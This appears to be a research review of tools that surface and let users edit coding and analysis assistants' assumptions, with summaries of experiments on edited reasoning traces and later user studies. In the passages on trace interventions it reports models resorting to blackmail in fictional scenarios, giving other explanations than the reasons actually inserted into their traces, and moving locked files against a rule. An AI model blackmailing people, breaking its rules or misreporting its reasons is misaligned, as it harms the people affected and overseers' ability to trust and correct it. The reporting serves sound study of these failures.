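Kasibatla and colleagues explain Aporia with the example of a conference organiser who wants to restrict who can see what on a web page about submitted papers. The organiser types this goal, and Aporia responds with yes-or-no questions, including whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. Clicking that question shows an argument for each answer, along with links to relevant code. The organiser answers yes and adds a comment that reviewers shouldn't see the authors' names either.

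The answer goes into the Decision Bank, a list that stays on screen and can be edited by the organiser at any time. The organiser can also add decisions that Aporia did not ask about, such as letting administrators see everything. For each decision, Aporia writes a separate suite of tests before it writes the feature. A short comment above each test summarises it, for example that a reviewer assigned to papers 2 and 3 can open paper 3. Pilot users had trouble connecting questions with the resulting decisions, so Kasibatla and colleagues gave each decision the same wording as its question and placed the question above the tests.

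In an ordinary plan, the same choice might appear as one sentence saying that reviewers' names should be hidden from authors. The organiser could agree with it without noticing that the agent had chosen single-blind review over double-blind. A question makes it clearer that there was a choice. Kasibatla and colleagues took this structure from older work on recording design rationale, which breaks a design into questions, possible answers and criteria for choosing between them.

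Yes-or-no questions suit assumptions about what the user wants, but they are less suited to facts about the data. A user may not know whether every rating is numeric, for example, and the assistant could check. An agent writes the tests from its reading of the decision, so if it misunderstands the organiser's comment, the tests and the code may both repeat the mistake. The organiser would have to notice the mistake in the summaries.

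In Waypoint, the agent records its assumptions in a plan, which it saves as a text file in the project. The plan opens with the intended result, what it leaves out, and which sources the agent did and did not inspect, then lists the assumptions with their evidence labels. The table gives an example of each, as if the Nivea ranking were a feature of the shop's website.

| Evidence | Example of an assumption | What goes with it |
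|---|---|---|
| Seen in the project's files | The import program stores ratings as text | The file and the name of the function |
| Taken from a named outside source | Ratings run from one to five | The source, plus a planned test or the consequence if false |
| To be tested later | Every rating can be converted to a number | A link to the test |
| Merely asserted | Shoppers expect to see Nivea Men | The consequence if false |

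Waypoint keeps these premises separate from design decisions. For each important decision, the plan gives the chosen approach, the reason for it and the alternatives the agent rejected. The agent can flag a decision that departs from the request, the existing code or common practice, or that affects something sensitive such as a security boundary. Each phase of the plan ends with acceptance criteria. If a program can check a criterion, the plan gives the command to run and the expected result. The agent cannot mark a criterion as met if it requires human judgement, such as how a page looks.

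Felder and colleagues had to make this file work for both the developer, who needs enough to judge the plan, and the agent, which needs every edit and command. Waypoint collapses the agent's details and links to existing code instead of copying it. Clicking a file reference opens the file next to the plan, so the developer can compare an assumption with its evidence.

The developer can comment on any passage, edit it, or reject an assumption. Waypoint treats whatever the developer does not reject as accepted. Felder and colleagues chose this default because they feared that people would click through a long series of confirmations without reading them. But the accepted plan does not distinguish assumptions the developer agreed with from those the developer skipped. A separate "not reviewed" status would preserve that information without requiring more clicks.

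### Reasoning as a tree or a graph

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, a system that turns a model's reasoning trace into a tree that the user can edit. Hippo is meant for personal decisions, such as where to go for spring break, and does not write code. DeepSeek-R1 produces the trace, and GPT-4o marks its topics and subtopics. Hippo then draws the tree one node at a time. For example, a branch on beach destinations might lead to a node on quieter beaches.

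GPT-4o also marks passages where the user's input would help. In the travel example, the trace includes "I should include some budget-friendly options too", which rests on an assumption about the user's budget. Hippo stops at that node with a clarifying question, which the user can skip. An early version stopped at every node, which required too much attention. Pang and colleagues also added a filter for repeated questions, because different branches often led to nearly identical questions.

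When the user finishes editing, the model writes its answer from the revised trace. Hovering over a sentence in the answer highlights the related nodes. GPT-4o finds these links by judging whether a node's text supports the sentence, as a premise supports a conclusion. A link is therefore evidence that the node supports the sentence, but it doesn't show that the node caused the model to write it. The method also can't link a sentence to an assumption that never appeared in the trace.

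*CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) maps the user's reasoning instead of the model's, in tasks such as planning trips and fitness programmes. The system extracts beliefs, constraints, preferences and factual claims from what the user writes. It connects them with arrows that show whether one makes another possible, limits it or determines it. For example, the size of a group may affect the type of accommodation, which affects how to divide the budget. A user who changes the group size can follow the arrows to see what else to reconsider.

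The system keeps recurring patterns of this kind for later tasks and labels each one active, uncertain, deprecated or cancelled. It also stores the assistant's proposals separately from the user's reasoning, and adds a proposal to that reasoning only when the user confirms it. Without this separation, the system could start treating a guess as the user's own preference if it stayed in the conversation long enough. A data-analysis assistant has the same problem if it excludes Nivea Men in one answer and then treats the exclusion as settled in the next.

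CogInstrument asks at most one clarifying question per turn. To choose it, the system scores each uncertain pattern:

*I* = *a*₁*U* + *a*₂*S* + *a*₃(1 − *C*) + *a*₄*R*.

Here *U* is the uncertainty about the pattern, *S* is how central it is to the graph, *C* is how much evidence covers it, and *R* is the risk of carrying it over from another task. The weights *a*₁ to *a*₄ are fixed. The system asks about the pattern with the highest score if that score exceeds a threshold.

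This formula adds its terms, whereas the expected-loss rule multiplies its terms, so a pattern with little uncertainty could still trigger a question if it were central enough. Wang and colleagues set the weights in pilot tests and describe the formula as a rule of thumb.

### Showing the planned operations

*ECHO* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a slide editor that shows the user what the assistant is about to do. A user might click on a title and ask the assistant to move it above an image and change it to the accent colour. The assistant replies with a short explanation and two structured operations, one for the position and one for the colour. The slide does not change until the user confirms them.

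ECHO first reads the slide file and finds an identifier for every element. When the user clicks the title, ECHO gets its identifier, so the assistant doesn't have to guess what "this" refers to. If the user hasn't selected anything and the request depends on the layout, ECHO sends a picture of the slide to a model that can process images. The assistant can only use operations from a fixed list. Fu and colleagues say this guarantees that every plan can be carried out, but a plan may still not be what the user wants.

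Users can see an assumption in the operations only if it affects something visible there. If the assistant has picked the wrong shade as the accent colour, the user may notice the colour value. But a planned filter for the Nivea task would help no more than a description of the code, because neither mentions the sub-brands. ECHO presents its guesses from past behaviour more explicitly. After a user has turned all the titles red, it suggests the same colour for later elements and lets the user decide.

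### Choosing between the layouts

The designs differ in when the user sees an assumption, how much appears with it, how finely the system divides the material, and what connects an item to the result.

| Design | When the user sees it | Amount shown together | One item | Link to the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | Before the code for each subgoal | One subgoal | An assumption and its action | Position directly above the code |
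| Phasewise | Before the plan and code | All relevant columns and the output | An assumption about a column or the output | Position under a column |
| Aporia | Before the code | Five questions and the list of decisions | A yes-or-no choice about behaviour | A test suite for each decision |
| Waypoint | Before the code, in the plan | The whole plan, with details folded away | A premise or a design decision | File references and tests |
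| Hippo | Before the final answer | A growing tree | A passage from the trace | Matches between nodes and sentences |
| CogInstrument | During the conversation | A graph and lists of reasons | A belief, constraint, preference or fact | Arrows between reasons, and checks of replies against them |
| ECHO | Before each edit | The operations for one request | An operation | The identifier of a slide element |

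Assumptions are easiest to correct early, but an early list misses the choices that come up during coding. A data-analysis tool could combine the two layouts by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, first showing the assumptions that affect the whole task, as in Phasewise, and then showing new ones above the steps where they arise, as in Stepwise.

The right size for an item depends on what the user might want to change. "The data are clean" is too broad because it covers both the brand names and the ratings, and a user who rejects it hasn't told the assistant which is wrong. An assumption should generally be split if someone could reasonably accept one part and reject the other. "All ratings are numbers on a five-point scale" should be two items, since a column of numbers could still mix two scales. Kasibatla and colleagues add that a decision should be concrete enough to check in the code.

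Placing an assumption beside the code that depends on it is the simplest way to link the two, and the user understands it without instruction. It works best when one assumption affects one block of code. If the same assumption about brand names affects a filter, a chart label and a total, the assistant has to repeat it or leave two of the three places unmarked. The assistant could instead link the assumption to line ranges in all three places, but those ranges must be updated when the code changes, and AssumptionMiner's errors show how hard it is to find the right lines even once.

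A file reference stays valid longer if it names a function instead of a line number. In Waypoint, the references attached to assumptions point to existing code that supports those assumptions, so they don't show where the agent will use them in new code. Tests check behaviour, so they continue to work when the code moves or the agent rewrites it. But they don't show the user where to look, and they cover only the cases someone has written. A builder who can manage both should use line ranges for reading and tests for detecting later changes.

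### Pinning down intent with tests

An assistant can also ask its question in the form of a test. TiCoder, the system in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues), shows the user an input with a proposed output and asks whether the output is right. The user can judge the example without reading any code.

In one TiCoder example, a user requests a function that returns true if a string contains "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The string "aa_bb" clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether "aa_bb_cc" does. TiCoder has a model generate several candidate programs and several tests, then runs every test on every program. It asks the user whether "aa_bb_cc" should return true. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that accept the string and may ask about another example. At the end, the user receives a ranked list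 of the remaining programs together with the approved tests.

To keep the number of questions low, TiCoder prefers tests on which the programs disagree. If *P* programs pass a test and *F* fail it, the score for the test is

min(*P*, *F*) / max(*P*, *F*).

With ten programs, an even split scores 1, and either answer removes half of them. A nine-to-one split scores 0.11, because one of the answers would remove only one program. If all ten agree, the score is 0. Programs that crash on a test don't count towards either side.

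The user can also answer that the test makes no sense, for example if it involves the square root of a negative number. In one version of TiCoder, a user who rejects a test can supply the correct output. This gives the system more information than a plain "no", but the user has to work out the answer.

For the Nivea task, a test could settle the assumption about the brand name by using a table with products branded "Nivea" and "Nivea Men" and asking whether both should appear. However, TiCoder might never present this test. If every candidate keeps only rows that read exactly "Nivea", they all give the same result, so the test scores 0 and ranks last. The method finds choices on which the model's attempts differ but is poor at finding an assumption that they all share. Aporia doesn't have this limitation because it derives its tests from explicit decisions, although it still has to generate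 the right question.

Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder with simulated users on two sets of short Python exercises. Within five questions, the chance that the first suggested program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average across four models. The simulated user took its answers from a reference solution and so was never wrong. A few well-chosen tests can therefore greatly improve the first suggestion, provided the user can judge them. Fakhoury and colleagues expect the method to be less practical when the tests need complicated set-up that a user cannot easily check.

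### Plan modes and specification files in current products

Commercial assistants have moved towards letting users review a plan, with less attention to individual assumptions. In *The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants*, Lau and Guo (2025) compared 58 products with 32 academic prototypes in mid-2025. They found that the products were converging on similar features and often emphasised speed, while the prototypes explored more ways to make users reflect on their work. Several leading products now have a plan mode, in which the agent studies the project and proposes changes before making them.

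In Claude Code's plan mode, as Anthropic describes it, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. Claude Code normally blocks edits to the source until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions that allow the user to bypass permission checks. The user can open the plan in a text editor and change it, ask for further planning, or approve it. Options for approval include reviewing each edit individually and starting the work in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in place of the user.

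This second option affects assumptions that come up after planning. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or an instruction file specifically relies on them. After a user approves a plan this way, Claude may not ask about every new ambiguity, so it has to record its guesses in the plan or the final report.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, puts more emphasis on asking questions before planning. According to Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the agent asks about the requirements, researches the code and writes a plan that the user can edit through chat or directly in a text file. Cursor saves the plan outside the project by default, but the user can move it into the project to share it with a team. Smith explains in *Introducing Plan Mode* that the plan includes file paths and references to code, and that the user can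 add or remove tasks. These references make the plan easier to check, but a file path doesn't state what the agent assumes about the file.

Codex has a similar mode that gathers context and asks questions before it starts. OpenAI's *Best practices* also suggests telling Codex to interview the user and challenge the user's assumptions when an idea is still vague. That can improve the request, but it differs from having Codex list its own assumptions.

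For longer work, the guide recommends a template called PLANS.md. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* explains how to add the template to a project and use another file, AGENTS.md, to tell Codex when to follow it. OpenAI reports that a very similar template let Codex work for more than seven hours from a single prompt.

Kiro and GitHub Spec Kit split the plan into several documents. Felder and colleagues describe a sequence of a specification of what the software should do, then a technical plan, then a list of tasks. The developer reviews each document before the tool generates the next, and so can catch an error in the specification before the agent builds a technical plan on it. However, because the documents are divided by stage of work, the same assumption may appear in all three without a record that connects them.

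In these products, the user can edit the plan, but its assumptions mostly remain ordinary sentences. Felder and colleagues describe the plans of current agents as flat text that doesn't show which parts need the developer's attention. For example, "Convert the ratings and sort the products" could be a sensible step in such a plan, but the user couldn't tell from reading it that the agent had looked at only a few ratings, or that a failed conversion would remove products from the answer.

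A team can add some of this information without changing the product by requiring a section on assumptions in its template. For each assumption, the section could give an identifier, the evidence, the steps that depend on it and what would happen if it were wrong. Waypoint gives Claude Code and Codex much of this structure through instruction files that the agents load when needed. It also adds a separate viewer for comments, rejected assumptions and links to files. With a template alone, the agent would still have to write and maintain the fields as text, and a reference to "step 3" could become wrong if someone inserted a step above it.

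## Making an edit change what the assistant does

When the user changes an assumption, the assistant has to update its later work to match. It can regenerate later steps, meaning the model writes them again, or it can keep a step's code and only rerun it. Stepwise and Phasewise regenerate everything below the edit, which is easy to build but also replaces steps unrelated to the edit.

### Regenerating everything below the edit

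Both prototypes by Kazemitabaar and colleagues store an analysis as a tree. Each block on the screen, such as a list of assumptions or a piece of code, is a node attached to the block before it. To generate the next block, the program builds a prompt from the nodes on the path from the current node back to the root. The prompt therefore includes the request and the blocks above the new one, but nothing from further down or from other branches.

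An edit stays pending until the user submits it, and the user can undo it before then. When the user submits it, the program saves the original version as a separate branch, continues the main branch from the edited version, and regenerates the blocks below the edit. A row of tabs lets the user return to older branches. The program doesn't create a branch when the user edits the last block, because there are no blocks below it to lose.

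Suppose the user has finished all four steps of the Nivea task in Stepwise and has corrected step 3 to extract numbers from rating cells that also contain words. The user then notices that Nivea Men is missing and changes the assumption above the filter in step 2. The program drops steps 3 and 4 from the main branch and has the model write them again. The correction to step 3 remains only in the old branch, and the model may repeat its original mistake.

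This happened to one of the 18 participants in the experiment, who found that regeneration had erased an edit they had made earlier, further down. Others learned to avoid such edits. One was unwilling to change anything near the start because "everything underneath it will drop", and wanted the system to highlight the parts that the change made invalid instead. Another worried about having to reread everything after each small change. A third liked how a change spread through the analysis, so the behaviour has some appeal when the user has no later work to lose.

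Edits to code cause the opposite problem, because they don't update the assumptions above them. If the user rewrites the filter to accept any brand name that begins with "Nivea", the line above it still reads "every Nivea product has the brand name Nivea". Anyone who relies on that line will misunderstand the analysis. If the user later changes something higher up, regeneration replaces the corrected filter with one based on the old assumption. Kazemitabaar and colleagues chose this one-way flow, in which each block depends only on what comes before it, because it is simple to understand. Some participants still wanted changes to pass in both directions.

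The model also sometimes appeared to ignore an edited assumption when it wrote the code. Kazemitabaar and colleagues don't report how often, but they suggest that a model can easily miss a small change in a long prompt with many instructions. They add that listing assumptions separately may lead users to expect the model to attend to each one more closely than it does. One remedy they propose is to let users inspect the prompt, with the effect of their edit highlighted. This would at least show users whether the edit reached the model.

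### Recording what depends on what

The alternative is to record which steps depend on each assumption and change only the steps that depend on the edited one. In the 1970s and 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers built programs called truth maintenance systems to keep track of conclusions drawn from assumptions that might turn out to be false. The kind Jon Doyle introduced in 1979 records the statements that directly produced each conclusion and traces these records back to find the underlying assumptions. De Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) describes a program that instead labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that support it, so it can look them up directly.

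One of de Kleer's examples has three variables with two possible values each, and every value requires a long calculation. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 calculations. A program that works through the variables in order and backs up to its latest choice after a failure needs 14, because it keeps its results for earlier variables but erases those for later ones whenever an earlier choice changes. A program that stores every result never needs more than six, since there are only six different calculations. Regenerating an analysis from the top down wastes work in the same way as the program that backs up.

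De Kleer's rule for reusing a result is short. Let *L* be a set of assumptions that supports the result, and let *C* be the set of assumptions currently in force. The result still holds if

*L* ⊆ *C*,

that is, if every assumption it needs is still in force. A result can have several supporting sets, and one of them is enough.

In the Nivea task, A1 is the assumption about brand names, A2 the one about numeric ratings and A3 the one about ties. Each step has one label for its code and another for its output, because the code may depend on fewer assumptions. For example, the brands the filter kept affect the sorted list but not the code that sorts it.

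| Step | Code rests on | Output rests on | If A1 changes | If A2 changes | If A3 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Keep the Nivea rows | A1 | A1 | Rewrite and run | Keep | Keep |
| 3. Convert the ratings | A2 | A1, A2 | Run again | Rewrite and run | Keep |
| 4. Sort and take five | A3 | A1, A2, A3 | Run again | Run again | Rewrite and run |

When the user decides that Nivea Men counts, the model rewrites only the filter. Steps 3 and 4 keep their code, including any corrections the user has made, and run again on the larger set of rows. If the user changes A1 back, the assistant can restore the old ranking without running anything, because the assumptions are the same as they were originally.

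De Kleer's records link assumptions and conclusions in both directions, so they also help when the user edits code. If the user changes the filter, the assistant can look up A1, mark it as possibly out of date, and propose new wording for the user to confirm.

The system can hold conclusions from conflicting assumptions at the same time, as long as each conclusion has its own label. An assistant could then show the rankings with and without Nivea Men side by side. The system also stores sets of assumptions that contradict each other, which de Kleer calls "nogood" sets. Suppose the shop's Nivea page includes Nivea Men, and the user adds the assumption that the ranking must cover every product on that page. The assistant could record that this assumption conflicts with A1 and warn the user if both are active.

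Rerunning a step isn't always enough, because an edit can also invalidate an earlier check. The assistant may have checked A2 by successfully converting every rating in the filtered table. That table left out the Nivea Men rows, and some of their ratings may contain words. The check therefore also depends on A1, so changing A1 should reset A2 to "unchecked". Otherwise, the unchanged conversion code could drop the products that the user just asked to include.

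The main difficulty is getting the records. In a truth maintenance system, the program that draws a conclusion also reports what the conclusion depends on. A language model that writes four steps from one long prompt doesn't report this, and anything in the prompt may have influenced any step. The assistant can find links between outputs by tracing which variables each step reads and writes. Links between assumptions and code are harder to recover afterwards, as AssumptionMiner's tracing errors showed.

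A builder can avoid some of this guesswork by generating each step in a separate call that includes only the assumptions relevant to it. If the prompt for step 3 leaves out A1, then A1 can affect that step's code only through something else in the prompt, such as a summary of the filtered rows. But the model then has less information about the whole task when it writes each step, so the steps may not fit together.

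Some errors in the records are also more serious than others. Recording a dependency that doesn't exist makes the assistant rewrite or rerun a step unnecessarily, while missing a real one leaves old code in place without any warning. When the assistant is unsure, it should flag the step and let the user choose whether to regenerate it, because regenerating every uncertain step automatically would overwrite the user's own edits.

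### Whether the edited text drives the model

Dependency records let the assistant find the steps it needs to rewrite, but the model still has to use the edited assumption when it rewrites them. The closest evidence on whether models do this comes from experiments in which researchers altered a model's reasoning trace and observed what the model did next.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models 50 questions that called for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each question had one answer that nearly always appeared, such as Einstein. They then inserted an instruction into each model's reasoning trace to leave that answer out, with either a plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, or an extreme one, such as hatred of humans. Each model answered every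 question 100 times in each condition, for 45,000 answers in all.

When a model left the answer out, the researchers asked it why. They counted the reply as disclosure only if the model gave the inserted reason as its own.

| Model | Answer included, no insertion | Answer included, plausible reason | Answer included, extreme reason | Disclosed plausible reason | Disclosed extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
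| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Text in a trace can therefore have a large effect on the answer. Asking the model afterwards is a poor way to find out whether the text affected its answer, since the models usually gave some other reason. The code and output are better evidence of whether an edit worked than the assistant's account of them.

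Inserted text had much less effect in a harder setting. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used fictional scenarios in which models often resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, for instance by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. They wrote some by hand and took others from another model's trace or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they had the model generate many possible next sentences and picked one with the intended meaning.

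The sentences from outside the trace had little effect on the final decision, while those the model had generated in context had larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, about 25% of handwritten sentences had no effect on the text immediately around the insertion, compared with 11% of generated ones. Handwritten sentences shifted the model's plan locally in 65% of cases, almost as often as generated ones (67%). The larger gap in final decisions suggests that the models often returned to their original plan after a handwritten sentence. Macar and colleagues observed that sentences from outside often fitted poorly and that models ignored or soon overwrote them.

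The two results are compatible. Hao and colleagues inserted a direct instruction about a simple list, and nothing in the task weighed strongly against following it. After a general expression of doubt, the model can still reach the same decision. An assumption that names a specific change, such as "brand names that begin with Nivea count as Nivea", is closer to the direct instruction.

Models can also recover from false statements in their traces. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took mathematics, science and logic problems that nine open-weight models had all solved. They interrupted each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes, such as inserting a false mathematical fact, adding a wrong step, replacing a step with Wikipedia text or paraphrasing the whole trace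 so far. The model then continued from each altered trace eight times.

In most conditions, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations for nearly every problem. Early changes did more damage than late ones, and larger models recovered better. Recovery often began with an expression of doubt such as "wait". Paraphrasing preserved the meaning but removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy. Irrelevant or false insertions could more than triple the length of the trace.

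This ability is useful when the inserted statement is wrong, but it could also lead the model to override a user's correction that appears wrong. The risk is greatest for factual assumptions. If the user enters "ratings run from one to ten" and the data stop at five, the model may revert to a five-point scale. It has no comparable basis for overriding a preference, such as the user's wish to include Nivea Men. When an edited assumption appears wrong, the assistant should tell the user rather than silently replace it.

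### Changing an assumption but keeping the old plan

*Computation, Not Memory*, by Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), has the experiment closest to editing an assumption above a finished plan. An agent has to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. Now and then, a background job locks or unlocks a file and reports which file it changed, but not whether the file is now locked. The agent has to work that out from the history. Mouseli and Moayedi tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

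The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked, and had each model write its reasoning for both. Neither model moved the locked file when using its own reasoning for that version. When they gave the models the reasoning from the unlocked version instead, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104. In those cases, the models followed the reasoning even though it contradicted the history above it.

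The researchers then changed only the statements about the lock in the finished reasoning trace. The model's command changed in only one pair. Mouseli and Moayedi conclude that the command follows the trace's conclusions and plan. If a trace ends with a decision to move a file, correcting an earlier sentence about its lock doesn't undo the decision. Similarly, if an assistant corrects A1 but leaves "keep rows where brand is exactly Nivea" in the plan, the model probably won't change the filter.

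A correct list of facts was not enough either. With no reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts to move or delete a file. When an accurate table of every lock came just before the command, the rate was 32%, and with the model's own reasoning it was 6%. The figures for Qwen3.5-9B were 40%, 16% and 4%. The table showed which files were locked, but the model still had to connect this to what it was allowed to do.

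Outdated notes could also do harm. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, but a later event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 10 cases when the prompt left out its earlier notes and in 31 when the prompt included them. With both the notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21 cases, still more than the 10 with neither.

Deleting a statement may not remove its influence. Macar and colleagues found that models often restated an idea after the researchers had removed it, and that plans were particularly persistent. In a separate test, they gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 reasoning traces in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved parts of each trace into a prompt without the hint. The more of the trace they moved, the more often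 the model chose the hinted answer. Similarly, after a user deletes an assumption, it can still affect the model through the reasoning that the model based on it.

### What carries over to a fresh prompt

A well-built assistant puts the edited assumption in a new prompt and has the model reason from there, rather than inserting the user's words into the middle of an old trace. This makes some of these findings less relevant. Handwritten sentences probably have a weak effect largely because they fit poorly with the surrounding trace, and a new prompt has no such trace. In a small case study, Hao and colleagues found that the model described an instruction as the user's request when it was in the user's prompt, but treated the same instruction as its own decision when it was in the trace. We therefore can't infer much from the low disclosure rates about how a model would explain an assumption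 that the user openly supplied.

The finding about edited lock statements applies if the new prompt includes the old plan. The assistant should therefore remove any plan, notes or reasoning that depended on the old assumption before it regenerates a step. The hint experiment also supports this precaution. Dependency records can identify which plan steps and code to remove, but a long trace may mix several assumptions, so it is safest to leave out the entire old trace.

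The lock table result is also relevant, because a list of assumptions in a prompt is much like a table of facts. It suggests letting the model reason about the edited list before it writes code. However, the table was used in a setting where the model could not reason at all, and both models were far smaller than the leading ones in late 2026. The experiment is therefore a reason to test this design choice, but it doesn't show how often a current assistant would ignore its list.

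### Correcting an assumption after the work has moved on

A fresh prompt is harder to arrange when several agents have been exchanging messages, since each keeps its own history and may have a web page or file open. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, which lets developers edit earlier messages in such a conversation. The system saves every agent's state before each message is processed. When a developer edits an old message, the system restores the agents to that point and starts a new session, keeping the old one for comparison.

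AGDebugger restores an agent's earlier state only approximately. For the web-browsing agent, it saves the address and the position on the page, but not everything running in the browser. It also can't reverse actions that have affected the outside world, such as sending an email, so editing the assumption behind such an action and regenerating comes too late to prevent it.

In the main study, eight participants each had 30 minutes to fix a failed run by a team of five agents. In one task, the team had to find how many times a certain baseball player batted in 1977, and its failed run had 71 messages. The participants made 24 edits, 14 of which added more specific instructions, such as telling the browsing agent to sort a table before reading the first row. Only two participants got the team to the right answer, both by editing messages near the beginning.

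Epperson and colleagues suggest that late edits have less effect because the model may still attend to the many earlier messages that conflict with them. That fits the findings on old plans and notes, but two successes are too few to tell whether the timing of the edits or their content made the difference. One switched the agents from searching the web to writing code, and the other simplified the plan. Participants also had trouble telling whether an edit had worked, because the agents could behave differently on a second run even if nothing was edited.

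A coding agent's old mistake can persist even when every prompt is fresh, because the mistake is in the code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured this effect with 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent received each request in a new conversation but worked on the code it had left after the previous one. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, and the agent never saw the results. The title refers to the agent's assumption that the earlier code works.

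The ten agents completed 51% of the chains on average, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. Depending on the agent, they completed 91% to 97% of requests when no earlier request was failing, and 61% to 83% when three or more were. Requests that follow a mistake also tend to be harder, which explains part of the drop. To allow for this, Cuadron and Gupta had agents attempt the same requests starting from the original developers' code, and the failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower.

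Once the agents' own code had passed the hidden tests, they built on it almost as successfully as on the developers' code. The problems came from mistakes that nobody had pointed out, which agents seldom found later. Without any message, they repaired between 8% and 30% of newly failing tests during the next request. When the researchers told them only that verification had failed and gave them one chance to fix the code, they repaired between 28% and 60%. Doing this after every failed request raised the average share of completed chains to 59%.

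Late correction can work. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than on code that had been right from the start. But the repairs also increased the share of chains in which an agent broke a previously passing test, by 3 to 9 percentage points. An assistant that changes an old assumption should therefore rerun the tests for its other assumptions too.

One round of naming the failing tests helped the agent about as much as three rounds of telling it only that its work had failed. When a user edits an assumption, the assistant could provide similar detail by passing on the old wording, the new wording and a list of the dependent code, although Cuadron and Gupta didn't test this. Asking an agent to review the finished code was a poor substitute for tests, because the agents were right only 53% of the time about whether an implementation was correct. The model's own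 review is therefore not a reliable way to confirm that an edit has taken effect.

### A paired-run test for an edit

A builder can test whether an edit takes effect by running the same task with and without it and comparing the results. Each version needs several runs because a model may write different code from the same prompt. Epperson and colleagues likewise recommend repeating an edit to distinguish a reliable fix from a lucky run.

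To test an edit, the builder needs a task whose outcome depends on the edited assumption. For the Nivea task, the builder could use a small table in which the highest-rated product belongs to Nivea Men. If assumption A1 excludes the sub-brands, that product should be absent from the answer, and if the builder changes A1 to include them, it should come first. Every run should start from a clean copy of the data and files, with the same model and settings. The builder should make the edit through the controls a user would have.

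Two further conditions make the comparison more informative. In one, the builder rewords A1 without changing its meaning, to see how much the result varies with wording alone. In the other, the builder makes the edit only after the assistant has finished the analysis. If this late edit works less often than an early one, old code or text is probably still influencing the result. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

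| Condition | Runs with the Nivea Men product in first place |
|---|---|
| Original A1 | 1 of 10 |
| A1 reworded, same meaning | 2 of 10 |
| A1 edited before any code exists | 9 of 10 |
| A1 edited after the analysis is finished | 5 of 10 |

The effect of an edit is the share of runs with the intended result after the edit, minus the share without it. Here, the early edit has an effect of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, a gap at least this large would arise in only about one test in a thousand if the edit made no difference. The gap between the early and late edits is less certain, because one at least as large would arise by chance in about one test in seven. The builder should do more runs before blaming the old code.

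The builder should compare the code as well as the output, since either can be misleading alone. Comparing the code as text isn't enough, because the model can write the same filter in several ways. It is better to run each version of a step on the same small table and compare the results.

| Filter | Final answer | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Same | Whether the edited text reached the prompt, and whether an old plan was still there |
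| New behaviour | Same | Whether later steps ran again, and whether they dropped the new rows |
| Same behaviour | Different | Whether another step changed, or the result varies without any edit |
| New behaviour | Different, as intended | Whether steps that don't depend on A1 kept their code |

The same set-up can test for the faults found in Stepwise and Phasewise. To test for lost work, the builder corrects step 3, edits A1 and checks that the correction is still there. The builder can also change the filter's code and check whether the assistant updates A1 or marks it as out of date. Changing A1 and then changing it back should restore the original ranking. If it doesn't, the assistant has kept something from the edit that its records don't show.

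## What users did in studies of data analysis and reasoning

An editable assumption helps only if users notice that it is wrong and correct it. Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested whether data analysts would do this with Stepwise and Phasewise. The analysts felt more in control than they did with a chat tool, but they didn't complete significantly more tasks, work faster or overlook fewer errors. Later studies of editable reasoning show a similar gap between how people rate a tool and what they achieve with it.

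### The experiment with Stepwise and Phasewise

The 18 participants came from a large research university. All of them could program in Python and regularly analysed data, and 14 used Python every day. Each participant did two tasks with Stepwise, two with Phasewise and two with a chat tool modelled on ChatGPT's data-analysis mode, which gave 108 attempts in total. All three systems used GPT-4 Turbo, and the researchers varied the order in which participants used them.

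The six tasks, including the Nivea request, came from ARCADE, a collection of data-analysis requests written by professional data scientists. The researchers altered each task so that it contained two problems the systems would not solve without help. One task was to find the 20 most popular Korean dramas with only one genre, using a table that listed some dramas' genre as "Unknown" and included some extreme vote counts. Another was to find the best-paid remote positions at US companies, using a table whose country codes needed cleaning.

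The experimenter told participants that finding and correcting the AI's mistakes was their responsibility. When a participant said that an answer was right, the experimenter checked it. If a problem remained, the experimenter gave a hint and the participant continued. An attempt counted as successful if the participant solved both problems within 15 minutes.

| Result | Chat | Stepwise | Phasewise |
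|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuccessful attempts, out of 36 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Hints needed | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Average time for successful attempts | 543 seconds | 588 seconds | 658 seconds |

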